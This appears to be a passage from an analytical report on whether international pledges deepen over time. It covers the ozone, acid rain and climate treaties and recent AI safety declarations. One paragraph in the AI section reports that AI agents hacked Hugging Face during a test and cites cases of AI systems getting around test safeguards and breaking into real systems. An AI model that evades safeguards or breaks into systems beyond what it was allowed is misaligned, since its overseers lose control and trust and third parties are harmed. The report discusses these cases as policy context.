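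They concluded that review alone gives governments little reason to make major changes. Its effect depends on the politics around it. For example, the IMF has the support of powerful countries, and the ILO's reviews work best alongside diplomatic pressure. Similarly, Poirier and Hoffman found that transparency provisions made no detectable difference to treaties' effects.

Raiser and colleagues did not weigh the studies by quality, so a weak study could count as much as a strong one. They also acknowledge that cause is hard to establish across such different systems. They left out the Montreal Protocol because others had already compared it with climate policy at length, so their review doesn't test Sabel and Victor's best example.

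### Learning to look compliant

Reviews can also become a formality. Raiser and colleagues cite research on earlier UN climate reviews, in which countries took part unevenly and the question-and-answer sessions risked becoming a ritual. Campaign groups may help make reviews look more effective than they are, because groups that want access to officials have a reason to soften their criticism. Governments can also learn which documents please reviewers, much as Shanghai's retail groups can earn points for paperwork.

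A government that expects other countries to shame it for a failed policy will want to hide the failure, although other governments could learn a lot from it. Sabel and Victor therefore wanted the first reviews to focus on which policies work rather than on whether pledges were too weak. But a friendly review puts less pressure on governments that are barely trying. At the International Labour Organization, experts identify the countries that break the rules, and a separate committee of governments, employers and workers then puts pressure on them. Raiser and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that combining expert review with pressure in this way achieves the benefits of both.

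Independent measurements make it harder to fake compliance. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, even though countries had reported almost no production for years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities inspected factories. A review that relied only on national reports would probably have missed the increase.

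## How a promised standard comes to be accepted as normal

Officials who file climate reports year after year may eventually stop asking whether their country should have a climate target. Political scientists call this norm internalization. A norm is a standard of appropriate behavior for a group such as governments, and a government has internalized one when its officials follow it as a matter of course, without calculating what they gain. A pledge that led to internalization could keep influencing policy after voters, campaigners and foreign critics had lost interest.

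### Persuasion, conformity and habit

Persuasion changes what officials believe. A finance minister who studies the evidence and concludes that cutting emissions is worth the cost will probably keep supporting cuts even if other countries give up.

A minister may announce a target because every other minister at the summit has one. Goodman and Jinks, in *Socializing States*, call this acculturation. It includes copying others and seeking status, neither of which requires belief in the standard. In *International Law and State Socialization* (2005), they complained that much of international law rests on the assumption that treaties must either coerce governments or persuade them. A government that pledges merely to conform needs only to look like the others, and may abandon the standard when they do.

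The legal scholar Harold Koh put more weight on habit. In his theory, as Hakimi summarizes it, people inside and outside government keep invoking an international rule and arguing about what it means until it becomes part of the country's own legal system. Irish officials, for example, have to check their decisions against the national climate plan, and they may well keep doing so after the ministers who wanted the checks have left. A critic at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, objected that Koh never explained how officials form the habit.

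*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) suggests that professional training helps explain how a standard comes to be accepted as normal. Training teaches people what to value, so a government's values change with the people it hires. During the cleanup of the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. Professions can also block a norm. Economists at the World Bank resisted some antipoverty projects because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

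### How a norm spreads between countries

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, committed people try to persuade governments to adopt it. Henry Dunant, for example, was a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped found what became the Red Cross and campaigned for the first Geneva Convention. Many norms never reach the second stage, but if enough governments agree, the norm "cascades" and others adopt it quickly, even without much pressure at home, because they want legitimacy or the good opinion of their peers. In the last stage, officials take the norm for granted.

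A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of countries have adopted it. After the Seneca Falls women's rights convention of 1848, it took 82 years for twenty countries to give women the vote, and another 48 followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations, but afterwards some did. This fits the theory, although many countries were also writing new constitutions in the 1940s and might have given women the vote anyway. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody can predict when a norm will tip.

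A small example shows why a norm might spread and why it might collapse. Suppose three of ten governments adopt a target out of conviction. A fourth will adopt one once three others have, a fifth once four others have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for all nine, so all ten end up with a target. If one of the original three then drops out, the tenth government sees only eight others with targets and drops its own. The ninth, which needs eight others, now sees seven and does the same. This continues until only the two remaining governments that acted out of conviction have targets. Real governments' thresholds are not so evenly spaced, and habit or self-interest may stop them from leaving. But a norm that depends on conformity alone can be fragile even when everyone follows it.

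Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms tend to gain acceptance more easily when they are clear and specific, or when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. By May 1997, for example, 60 governments supported a ban on landmines, and by December more than twice as many had backed the treaty. Climate targets fit this pattern less well, because nobody can trace the harm to a particular flood victim back to a particular power station.

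### The five phases of the spiral model

In 1999, Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink described how human rights norms can take hold inside a repressive country. Their "spiral model" has five phases, which *Introduction and overview* (Risse and Ropp, 2013) restates.

| Phase | What the government does | What moves it to the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| Repression | Abuses people and silences critics | Activists get enough information abroad to start a campaign |
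| Denial | Rejects criticism as foreign interference | Campaigners and democratic governments keep up the pressure |
| Tactical concessions | Frees a few prisoners, tolerates some protest or signs treaties | Domestic activists use the opening to organize, and policy or the regime changes |
| Prescriptive status | Ratifies treaties, changes laws, creates human rights bodies and accepts the norm in official language | Supporters of the norm use foreign help to defeat its domestic opponents |
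| Rule-consistent behavior | Complies over a long period | – |

A government usually makes its first concessions because they seem to require giving up little. They can lead it to give up more than it expected, since they make it easier for people to organize. The government may then concede more, or it may crack down, so countries do not always move closer to accepting the standard.

The original case studies included successes such as Chile, South Africa and Poland, as well as harder cases such as Guatemala and Indonesia. Risse and Börzel (2012) acknowledge in *Human Rights* that human rights in authoritarian countries almost always improved through regime change, with Morocco the one exception. Foreign pressure may have helped change those regimes, but democracy might have improved human rights without any international norm.

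By 2013 every country had ratified at least one human rights treaty, and statistical studies had found that ratification did not by itself lead to compliance. Risse and Ropp conceded that they had not explained well enough how governments get from commitment to compliance. In their 1999 model, they had also assumed that governments controlled their whole territory, and they had neglected powerful countries.

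The revised theory allows for governments that are willing but unable to comply. It has four mechanisms: coercion, incentives, persuasion and help with building capacity. Risse and Börzel consider persuasion by argument alone extremely rare in international affairs. They also expect compliance to be harder when a government must rely on others to carry out its promise. A central government can stop its army from torturing prisoners more easily than it can stop local police forces. Climate targets depend even more on others, since emissions come from millions of companies, farms and homes.

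Governments that care about their standing are easier to shame, but under the revised theory some have enough prestige to argue back. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the US administration managed for a time to dispute whether the ban on torture applied universally.

### Adopting the words without the practice

A country can get stuck in the model's fourth phase, with the right laws, offices and speeches but no change in behavior. Sociologists call this decoupling. Acculturation makes decoupling likely, because other governments notice a new climate ministry much more easily than whether it has any effect.

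The Sustainable Development Goals, a set of 17 goals and 169 targets that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2015, offer a large body of evidence. Governments negotiated the goals together, but each decides how to pursue them and reports voluntarily, so they work much like self-set pledges. In 2022, 61 scholars published an assessment of more than 3,000 studies in the journal *Nature Sustainability*. They looked for changes in laws and policies, in institutions, and in how people talked about sustainable development.

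Scholars found that the UN's Sustainable Development Goals had mostly changed how governments talked. At the UN, 176 countries had presented voluntary reviews, and many governments cited the goals in policy documents. Some had set up new units or coordinating bodies. But the scholars found little evidence that governments had moved substantial money towards the goals, and governments tended to choose goals that supported policies they already favored. Under South Africa's electricity plan, adopted four years after the goals, coal would still supply 59% of the country's power in 2030.

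If anything, the method probably exaggerated the effects, because many of the studies assumed that the goals caused any change in line with them after 2015. However, the assessment covered research only up to April 2021, and norms can take decades to spread. The goals had also given campaigners a standard to hold governments to, which could matter later even where officials adopted the language without meaning it. Still, a government can evidently talk about a standard for years without it affecting the budget.

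### The second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement

Making a climate pledge takes little effort, so it is hard to tell how many governments do it out of conviction or habit and how many do it to fit in. The second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was an unintended test. If governments were pledging mainly because others did, the departure of the world's second-largest emitter should have made some of them reconsider.

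On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, abandoning a pledge the Biden administration had made weeks earlier. The withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, and the country is due to leave the UN's underlying climate convention in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). The US government had clearly not come to accept the promised standard as normal. American emissions should still fall, but *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports a UN estimate that recent policy changes will add 0.9 billion tonnes to them by 2030, about as much as Japan emits in a year.

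No other country left the Paris Agreement after the first US withdrawal, according to the Washington Post's *Argentina President Javier Milei considers exiting Paris agreement with Trump*, and none appears to have left after the second. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, counted 197 nations at the talks in Antalya. Governments also kept making pledges. Only 60 parties had filed one for 2035 by the end of September 2025 (UN News, 2025), but a year later the COP 31 Presidency counted 167. More than 100 therefore filed after Trump's announcement, although that number probably includes the 27 EU members, which share a single pledge.

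The new pledges were not much more ambitious. Climate Action Tracker found that they left its projection of warming unchanged, and that progress in some countries had offset backsliding in others for five years. That pattern began well before Trump's return, so he can't have caused all of it. The UN's projection, which assumes that governments keep their pledges, rose by 0.3°C in 2026, and about half of the increase came from removing the American pledge. There was no general collapse, but other governments did not make up for the American exit, and nobody knows what they would have pledged if the United States had stayed.

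Argentina came closest to following. Its president, Javier Milei, had said that he did not believe in human-caused climate change. In November 2024 his foreign minister said the government was reevaluating its climate strategy, but that it did not deny climate change and agreed with measures to limit it. Argentina stayed in the agreement. At the 2025 talks it let the final text pass and then voiced its objections, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina voices reservations over COP30 final communiqué*. In April 2026 the government dissolved two of its main climate offices, Climate Action Tracker reports. Staying in the agreement while dissolving these offices is an unusual kind of decoupling.

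Many state politicians in the United States continued to support the agreement. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that governors and members of Congress filled venues in Antalya and promised that the country would return. California had extended its emissions trading system to 2045 the previous year, but Pennsylvania dropped its plan to join a regional one. Most large American companies with net-zero targets kept them, while the big banks left their climate alliance. The states and companies that stayed committed may be those whose voters or customers wanted them to.

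### Telling internalization from interest

Governments have good reasons to stay in the Paris Agreement whether or not they have internalized its standards. Membership requires little of them, and poorer countries hope for climate finance. China's environment minister said in June 2026 that the absence of individual countries would not even slow the process, according to AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026). But China also has a commercial interest in the process, since it makes most of the world's solar panels. Argentina had a commercial motive to stay because the trade deal its regional bloc negotiated with the European Union in 2024 lets either side suspend it if the other leaves Paris.

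The landmine ban also shows that a norm can spread without the great powers. The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions gained support partly because the great powers opposed them. Any country can give up its landmines and protect its own civilians, whatever the United States does. But emissions cuts invite free riding, so governments could accept the norm and still delay their own cuts if a large emitter leaves the climate agreement.

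Better evidence of internalization would come from governments that kept a target after it became expensive, especially when few people were watching. An incoming government that disliked the target would leave the climate staff and checks in place because removing them seemed strange. Cabinet papers would cover how to meet the target, not whether to have one. Argentina does not meet these criteria.

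The way governments explain themselves can also show whether they recognize a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt it had to justify keeping landmines in South Korea, which implied that it recognized a norm against them. In October 2026 the White House offered no such justification for abandoning its climate pledge, and a spokeswoman accused the UN of pressuring countries to meet "arbitrary climate goals". Argentina's foreign minister, by contrast, had insisted that his government believed in limiting climate change even while it considered leaving. That suggests Argentina felt some pressure to conform, but it is weak evidence that anyone in the government had changed their mind.

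## Whether shallow agreements grow deeper

Argentina found it easy to stay in the Paris Agreement because membership required so little. Many diplomats consider such low requirements a strength. They plan to begin with an agreement weak enough for everyone to accept, use it to build institutions and knowledge, and tighten it later. They often start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and regular meetings, and then negotiate protocols with specific limits. Successive strengthening with little or no backward movement is usually called ratcheting.

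If shallow agreements do grow deeper, a pledge that changes nothing when a government makes it may still lead to a later one that changes what the government does. If they don't, governments may spend decades on a weak agreement that gives them an excuse not to negotiate a better one.

### How early action could change later incentives

Even weak rules may encourage companies to develop substitutes, which usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. Those companies then want stricter rules, because a ban on the old product brings them customers. Governments may also come to trust one another after some years of honest reporting. If a treaty sets dates for revision, opponents of a stricter rule have to argue against it instead of waiting for governments to drop the subject.

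The political scientist Thomas Hale built some of these ideas into a theory in his 2020 article "Catalytic Cooperation." Hale points out that cutting emissions often benefits the country that does it, for instance through cleaner air, and that some countries gain much more than others. Early action can also make later action cheaper or more attractive for everyone else, whereas many models of climate politics treat it as a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs. An agreement that lets keen governments start and brings everyone back regularly may therefore achieve more than one that demands equal sacrifices at the outset.

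Suppose five governments differ in how much they gain at home from adopting clean power. Adopting it would cost a government 10 points, minus 2 points for each government that has already done so.

| Government | Gain at home | Cost once the governments above it have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 2 |

On their own, none of the governments would start, because even A would lose a point. If a pledge persuades A to accept that loss, B, C and D follow out of self-interest. E stays out unless someone pays or penalizes it. This chain is more durable than one where governments adopt a target just to conform, because clean power stays cheap even if A later changes its mind. But if an unrelated invention had cut the cost to 8 points, A and B would have started the chain without any pledge.

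Negotiators have tried to build on a weak first agreement for three large pollution problems.

| Problem | Weak first agreement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1985: share research and information | 1987: halve the use of CFCs; 1990 and 1992: end it; 2016: cut the gases that replaced them |
| Acid rain | 1979: try to limit air pollution | 1985: cut sulphur by 30%; 1994: different cuts for each country; 1999: limits on four pollutants |
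| Climate change | 1992: rich countries aim to return to 1990 emissions by 2000 | 1997: binding targets for industrialized countries; 2015: self-set pledges from nearly all countries |

### From Vienna to Montreal

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 did not limit any chemical. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict CFCs in aerosols, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and neither side gave way. But governments adopted a resolution to keep negotiating and aim for a protocol in 1987, and they agreed on one in Montreal that year.

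Much had changed in those two years for reasons unrelated to the convention. In May 1985, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits. A legal settlement with an environmental group had also committed the US Environmental Protection Agency to decide on new CFC rules in 1987. The convention gave governments a forum and a date for negotiations, but these events probably did more to change what they were willing to sign.

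*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) attributes American leadership on the Montreal Protocol largely to technology. According to the paper, the big American producers had reason to lobby for the treaty because they had already developed acceptable substitutes. This dates the substitutes too early, since some of the most important were still in toxicity tests two years after the protocol was signed. Companies had promising chemicals in 1987, but the protocol gave them a much better reason to build factories to make them.

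The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler made a stronger case against the protocol in 1997. They studied cuts in CFC emissions by about 60 countries between 1986 and 1989. The protocol's first limit, a freeze at 1986 levels, applied only from the middle of 1989, yet many countries had already made substantial cuts. Richer and politically freer countries cut more, roughly as one would expect if each country acted in its own interest. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the protocol may only have formalized cuts that governments were prepared to make anyway.

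However, governments signed the protocol in September 1987, in the middle of the period, so companies may have made some of the cuts to prepare for it. The study also ends too early to show whether countries would have ended CFC use by 1996 on their own.

The protocol probably contributed more to its later tightening than the Vienna Convention had to the first limits. Its technical committees showed governments what was feasible, and its trade restrictions and fund brought in countries that might have stayed out. Its voting rules also helped. If members can't reach consensus on tightening the limits for a chemical already covered, a two-thirds majority can do it, and the decision binds every member without further ratification. Governments still have to ratify amendments that add new chemicals.

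### Sulphur and acid rain

The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution grew out of the same East–West diplomacy as the Helsinki Final Act. Norway and Sweden wanted firm limits on sulphur, which was acidifying their lakes. Britain and West Germany, two of the largest emitters, resisted. Governments promised only to try to reduce air pollution gradually, as far as possible. The governments also supported a shared network of measuring stations, which helped scientists estimate how much of each country's sulphur landed on its neighbors.

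West Germany changed sides in 1982, after reports that its own forests were dying. In 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol in Helsinki to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Together, they cut emissions by more than half.

Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova tested in 2005 whether the protocol had caused the cuts in emissions. Countries that ratified it had cut their emissions significantly, but after accounting for governments' choice of whether to ratify, the researchers found no discernible effect of the protocol itself. Britain refused to sign, yet its emissions had also fallen by more than 30% by 1993.

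A protocol that didn't cut emissions could still have led to a better one. The next sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, gave each country its own target, and Britain accepted a cut of 80% by 2010. Negotiators used computer models to find where spending on cuts would do the most to protect sensitive soils and lakes. They could not have done this in 1979, and the convention had since paid for or organized much of the science that made it possible.

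Britain might have taken much of that step without the convention. Its power companies were already switching from coal to gas, and a 1988 European Community directive had obliged it to cut sulphur from its large power plants. The Community, unlike the convention, had a court that could enforce its rules. In 2003 the economists Michael Finus and Sigve Tjøtta estimated that many of the Oslo targets required smaller cuts than countries would have chosen out of self-interest, which would make even the supposedly deep stage shallow. The convention probably improved how governments divided the cuts, but it is much less clear that it increased the total.

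### The climate convention, Kyoto and Paris

The 1992 climate convention included a scheduled review, and at first the review worked as its designers had hoped. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, governments concluded that rich countries' promises were inadequate. Two years later they agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which set those countries binding emissions targets that averaged about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008–2012.

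This deepening did not last. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Kyoto's rules required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30%. Canada was heading for a large shortfall and withdrew before the rule could apply. Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created those targets took legal force on the period's last day.

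With the Paris Agreement, governments gave up negotiated targets in exchange for pledges from almost every country. Many more countries made commitments, but those commitments were legally weaker. Like the ozone treaties, the climate convention had regular meetings, expert advice and dates for revision. But climate policy lacked the Montreal Protocol's other advantages, such as readily available substitutes, and governments had no way to outvote countries that objected.

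### Whether agreements that start weak deepen more

Three famous cases can't show whether starting weak usually works. Downs tried a broader test in 1998. Two years later, he, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom published *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design*, a longer critique of a school of thought they called transformationalism. Its supporters advise negotiators to include nearly every country, keep the first obligations weak, require near-unanimity for decisions and avoid coercion. They expect governments to come to want more cooperation as they talk and share information.

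The test used 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Of these, 14 had all the features that transformationalists recommend. Another seven began with fewer members and stronger enforcement, then admitted others later. Downs and colleagues scored each agreement's depth by how much its members' behavior had changed since they signed.

| | Began broad and weak | Began small and enforced |
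|---|---|---|
| Number of agreements | 14 | 7 |
| Depth reached by the median agreement | Baseline | 53% greater |
| Other result | Nearly a third had achieved nothing | Membership grew by 308% on average |

The difference in depth remained after they controlled for the number of members. Across all 50 agreements, deeper agreements also tended to have stronger enforcement (a correlation of 0.74), as Downs and colleagues had predicted in 1996.

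The results are weaker evidence against starting with a weak agreement than they appear. Governments that form a small, strict agreement are usually the ones that most want to act, so they might have changed their behavior more than other governments under any agreement, or without one. This is the same selection problem that the sceptics find in other people's evidence. Their test also measures change from the date of signature, so it counts any improvement that came from cheaper technology as an effect of the agreement. Seven agreements are a very small sample, and it is easier to quadruple the membership of a small agreement than of a treaty that most countries have already joined. Downs described the measure of depth as crude and advised readers to treat the data with scepticism.

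The argument about delay is more persuasive. If governments wait for the most reluctant to agree, the others may lose years when they could have acted. France and West Germany, for example, founded the European Coal and Steel Community with four neighbors in 1951 and did not weaken it to suit Britain, which joined more than twenty years later. Downs also notes that international talks often leave preferences unchanged, as in the decades of negotiation over Cyprus. But a small club works only if its members can achieve something without the countries outside it. A climate club without the largest emitters would leave most of the problem unsolved, although its members could still make clean technology cheaper.

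### Three rounds of Paris pledges

Governments have had three chances to strengthen their self-set pledges under the Paris Agreement. The table shows UNEP's projections of warming by 2100 if governments kept their pledges.

| Pledge round | Main target year | Projected warming |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2030 | Up to 3.5°C |
| 2020–21 | 2030 | 2.7°C |
| 2025–26 | 2035 | 2.6°C |

UNEP has changed its methods over the years, so small differences between these figures mean little. New methods accounted for 0.1°C of the apparent improvement in its 2025 report, according to UN News.

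The 2020–21 round of pledges is the best evidence for a ratchet. The European Union raised its 2030 target from at least 40% below 1990 levels to at least 55%, and Japan went from 26% below 2013 levels to 46%. But UNEP calculated in 2021 that the new pledges would leave 2030 emissions only 7.5% lower than the old ones would have, and only about half of the new pledges were clearly stronger. Brazil and Mexico revised their baselines in ways that allowed higher emissions. The schedule gave governments an occasion to promise more, but domestic politics also mattered. The United States, for example, made a much stronger pledge in 2021 because it had elected a different president.

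In the latest round, most governments have added targets for 2035 without revisiting those for 2030. Japan Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"* says that no G20 member had by then strengthened its 2030 target. The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026) reports that pledges submitted in the following year barely changed projected warming. Projected warming falls to 2.1°C if every net-zero promise is included, compared with 2.2°C under the same optimistic assumption in 2021.

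UNEP's October 2026 report also compares the new pledges with what the temperature goals require. The figures below are cuts from 2025 levels, taken from Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints part of the report's summary.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, fully delivered | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest possible overshoot | 18% | 45% |

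The gap between pledges and the 1.5°C goal in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes on UNEP's new measure, but would have been 25 billion on the measure UNEP used a year earlier. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report, warns that the smaller gap does not reflect progress. Governments have delayed so long that UNEP had to adopt an easier benchmark that allows more warming before temperatures fall again.

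A second UN assessment estimates that 154 countries' pledges would cut global emissions by 6% between 2019 and 2035, or by 9% if countries also met targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid. The UN had estimated 10% a year earlier, which points to backsliding. But the earlier figure included the United States and relied on modeling for many pledges that governments had not yet submitted, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

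Governments have not agreed on how to improve the next round of pledges. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that the November talks also failed to reach consensus on guidance for what pledges should contain. The issue moves automatically to the next session.

### Stronger numbers, lower emissions and cheaper technology

Pledges can get stronger on paper without requiring a government to change anything. If a country's emissions are already falling by 2% a year, its government can promise a cut of 10% after five years, 18% after ten and 26% after fifteen. Each pledge goes further than the last, as the Paris Agreement expects, but each has a depth of zero. In practice, Rogelj notes, countries on track to meet their pledges typically have targets much weaker than the cuts their current trends would produce.

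Actual emissions rose by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but by only 0.8% a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 8% higher than the 58.4 billion tonnes they reached. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. The earlier trend is a poor guide to what would have happened without pledges, because it includes the years when China was industrializing fastest.

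Cheaper technology is the most impressive change. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts made at the time of the Paris Agreement. *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with helping to spur renewable energy. That is plausible for the past decade, but the fall in costs began much earlier. Germany began guaranteeing payments for renewable power in 1991, a year before the climate convention, and greatly expanded them in 2000. Chinese manufacturers then scaled up production to supply Germany and other subsidized markets.

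This history fits Hale's theory that early movers change everyone else's incentives. But Germany passed its first law before the convention existed, so the convention can't have caused it. The 2000 law may be partly a result of Kyoto, under which Germany had accepted a demanding target, but it also came from a new government that included the Green party.

### Cause or forerunner

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that replaced CFCs, allow a rare comparison between two treaties. They don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol covered them from 1997 as part of a basket of gases, so a country could meet its target without cutting HFCs, and world use grew. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment, which requires most industrialized countries to cut them by 85% by 2036 and most developing countries by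 80% by 2045.

The Montreal Protocol already had expert committees that understood refrigeration, a fund for developing countries and a tested method of phasing out one chemical at a time. Governments used all of them to deal with HFCs, which is good evidence that an established institution can make a deeper commitment possible. Technology had also advanced, and some chemical companies already sold replacements for HFCs. But by 2016 the treaty had been demanding for decades, so its success with HFCs shows the value of building on a strong agreement and is weaker evidence about agreements that start out weak.

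East Asia's weak agreement on acid rain has not grown deeper, and it may have mattered little. Since 2001, governments there have run a joint network to monitor acid deposition, much as Europe did, but they have never agreed to binding cuts. China nevertheless reduced its sulphur emissions by about three-quarters in the decade after 2007, according to satellite estimates, mainly by fitting scrubbers to power plants and tightening its own rules.

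The first agreement therefore seems to have been useful in all three sequences but rarely the main cause of what followed. The Vienna Convention supplied a deadline, the acid rain convention supplied measurements, and the climate convention has kept governments meeting for more than thirty years. Governments adopted demanding limits when substitutes were within reach, influential companies or voters wanted action, and reluctant countries had something to lose by staying out.

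## What governments have promised on AI safety

Governments' agreements on AI safety resemble the weak first treaties on ozone, acid rain and climate. The AI agreements set shared aims for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) but almost no duties that a government could fail to meet. Companies have made most of the specific promises.

Under these agreements, leaders sign a shared text and then decide for themselves what it requires of their country, whereas the Paris climate treaty requires each government to write its own target. In practice, the shared text leaves governments about as much freedom as a self-set pledge would.

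### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories, including the United States and China, agreed to work together to identify the risks of frontier AI and to keep meeting. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would develop proposals for thresholds at which a model's risks should count as severe, before a summit in France in February 2025. The French summit's final statement contained no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

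Sixteen companies made a more precise promise in Seoul. By the French summit, each would publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and when it would refuse to develop or release a model.

### The Call for Control

In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which mentions recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and breaking into real systems. At the launch, 22 leaders signed it, from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) incorrectly gives the total as 22 countries.

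The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach dangerous capabilities.

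The text only calls for action, so a leader who signed it and then did nothing would not have broken a promise. It also calls on companies for mandatory testing, which only a government can impose. The following day, Aguirre reports, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

The United States had joined a milder statement in June. According to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), Trump and the leaders of six other large democracies said they would ask officials to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

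### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta. Only five of the 20 countries behind the Call for Control signed the declaration. The United States and China signed neither text, so the government with the most authority over the American signatories has not made these promises itself.

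The table sets out the main clauses.

| Clause | Who must act | By when | What would show success | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Governments, researchers and developers | No date | A published framework with shared technical standards | Nobody named |
| Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | All signatories | No date | Comparable findings in a working repository | Nobody named |
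| Ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize | All signatories | No date | Evaluations showing that developers meet the standards | National authorities and independent evaluators, who check the companies |
| Clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | Governments | No date | New or amended laws | Nobody named |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and be able to shut models down | Developers | No date | Published disclosures and tested shutdown mechanisms | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |
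| Share information on serious incidents | Governments and developers | No date | Prompt reports, most of them probably confidential | Nobody named |
| Offer whistleblowers secure, confidential channels | Governments | No date | A working channel and protection from retaliation | Nobody named |

To show that a government has broken a promise, a researcher needs a specific action to check for and a deadline. Without a deadline, the researcher can record that a government has kept a promise but can rarely show that it has broken one, because the government can say it is still working on it.

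The whistleblower clause is the easiest to check, since a government either offers a confidential channel or doesn't. But the clause may not require some governments to change anything. Finland, France and the Netherlands are covered by a 2019 EU directive on protecting whistleblowers, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI law. These three governments could claim full compliance by pointing to these existing measures. A government with no such protections might need to pass a new law.

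Researchers could also count published evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, already tests models and publishes some of its results, so outsiders could see whether it publishes more and adopts a common format. However, each government decides which findings are too sensitive to release, and a government that tests no models has nothing to publish. Anyone will be able to see whether the shared repository exists, but all 18 signatories are responsible for creating it, so it will be hard to blame any one of them if it never appears.

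The wording on incidents is much weaker. The signatories say they are committed to sharing information, but they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. A government could satisfy this wording by holding a meeting. Even if governments exchanged incident reports, outsiders usually wouldn't know one was missing unless they learned of the incident some other way.

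The companies' promise to disclose capabilities and risks is easier to assess, because researchers can check it each time a developer releases a model. If the developer has published nothing about the model's risks, they can reasonably call that a breach.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China made a separate agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported the White House's version, in which the dialogue would meet "by November". Few other government promises on AI have a deadline.

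Officials still had to settle basic questions. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed several for the November talks, including which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what to do if one side didn't. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

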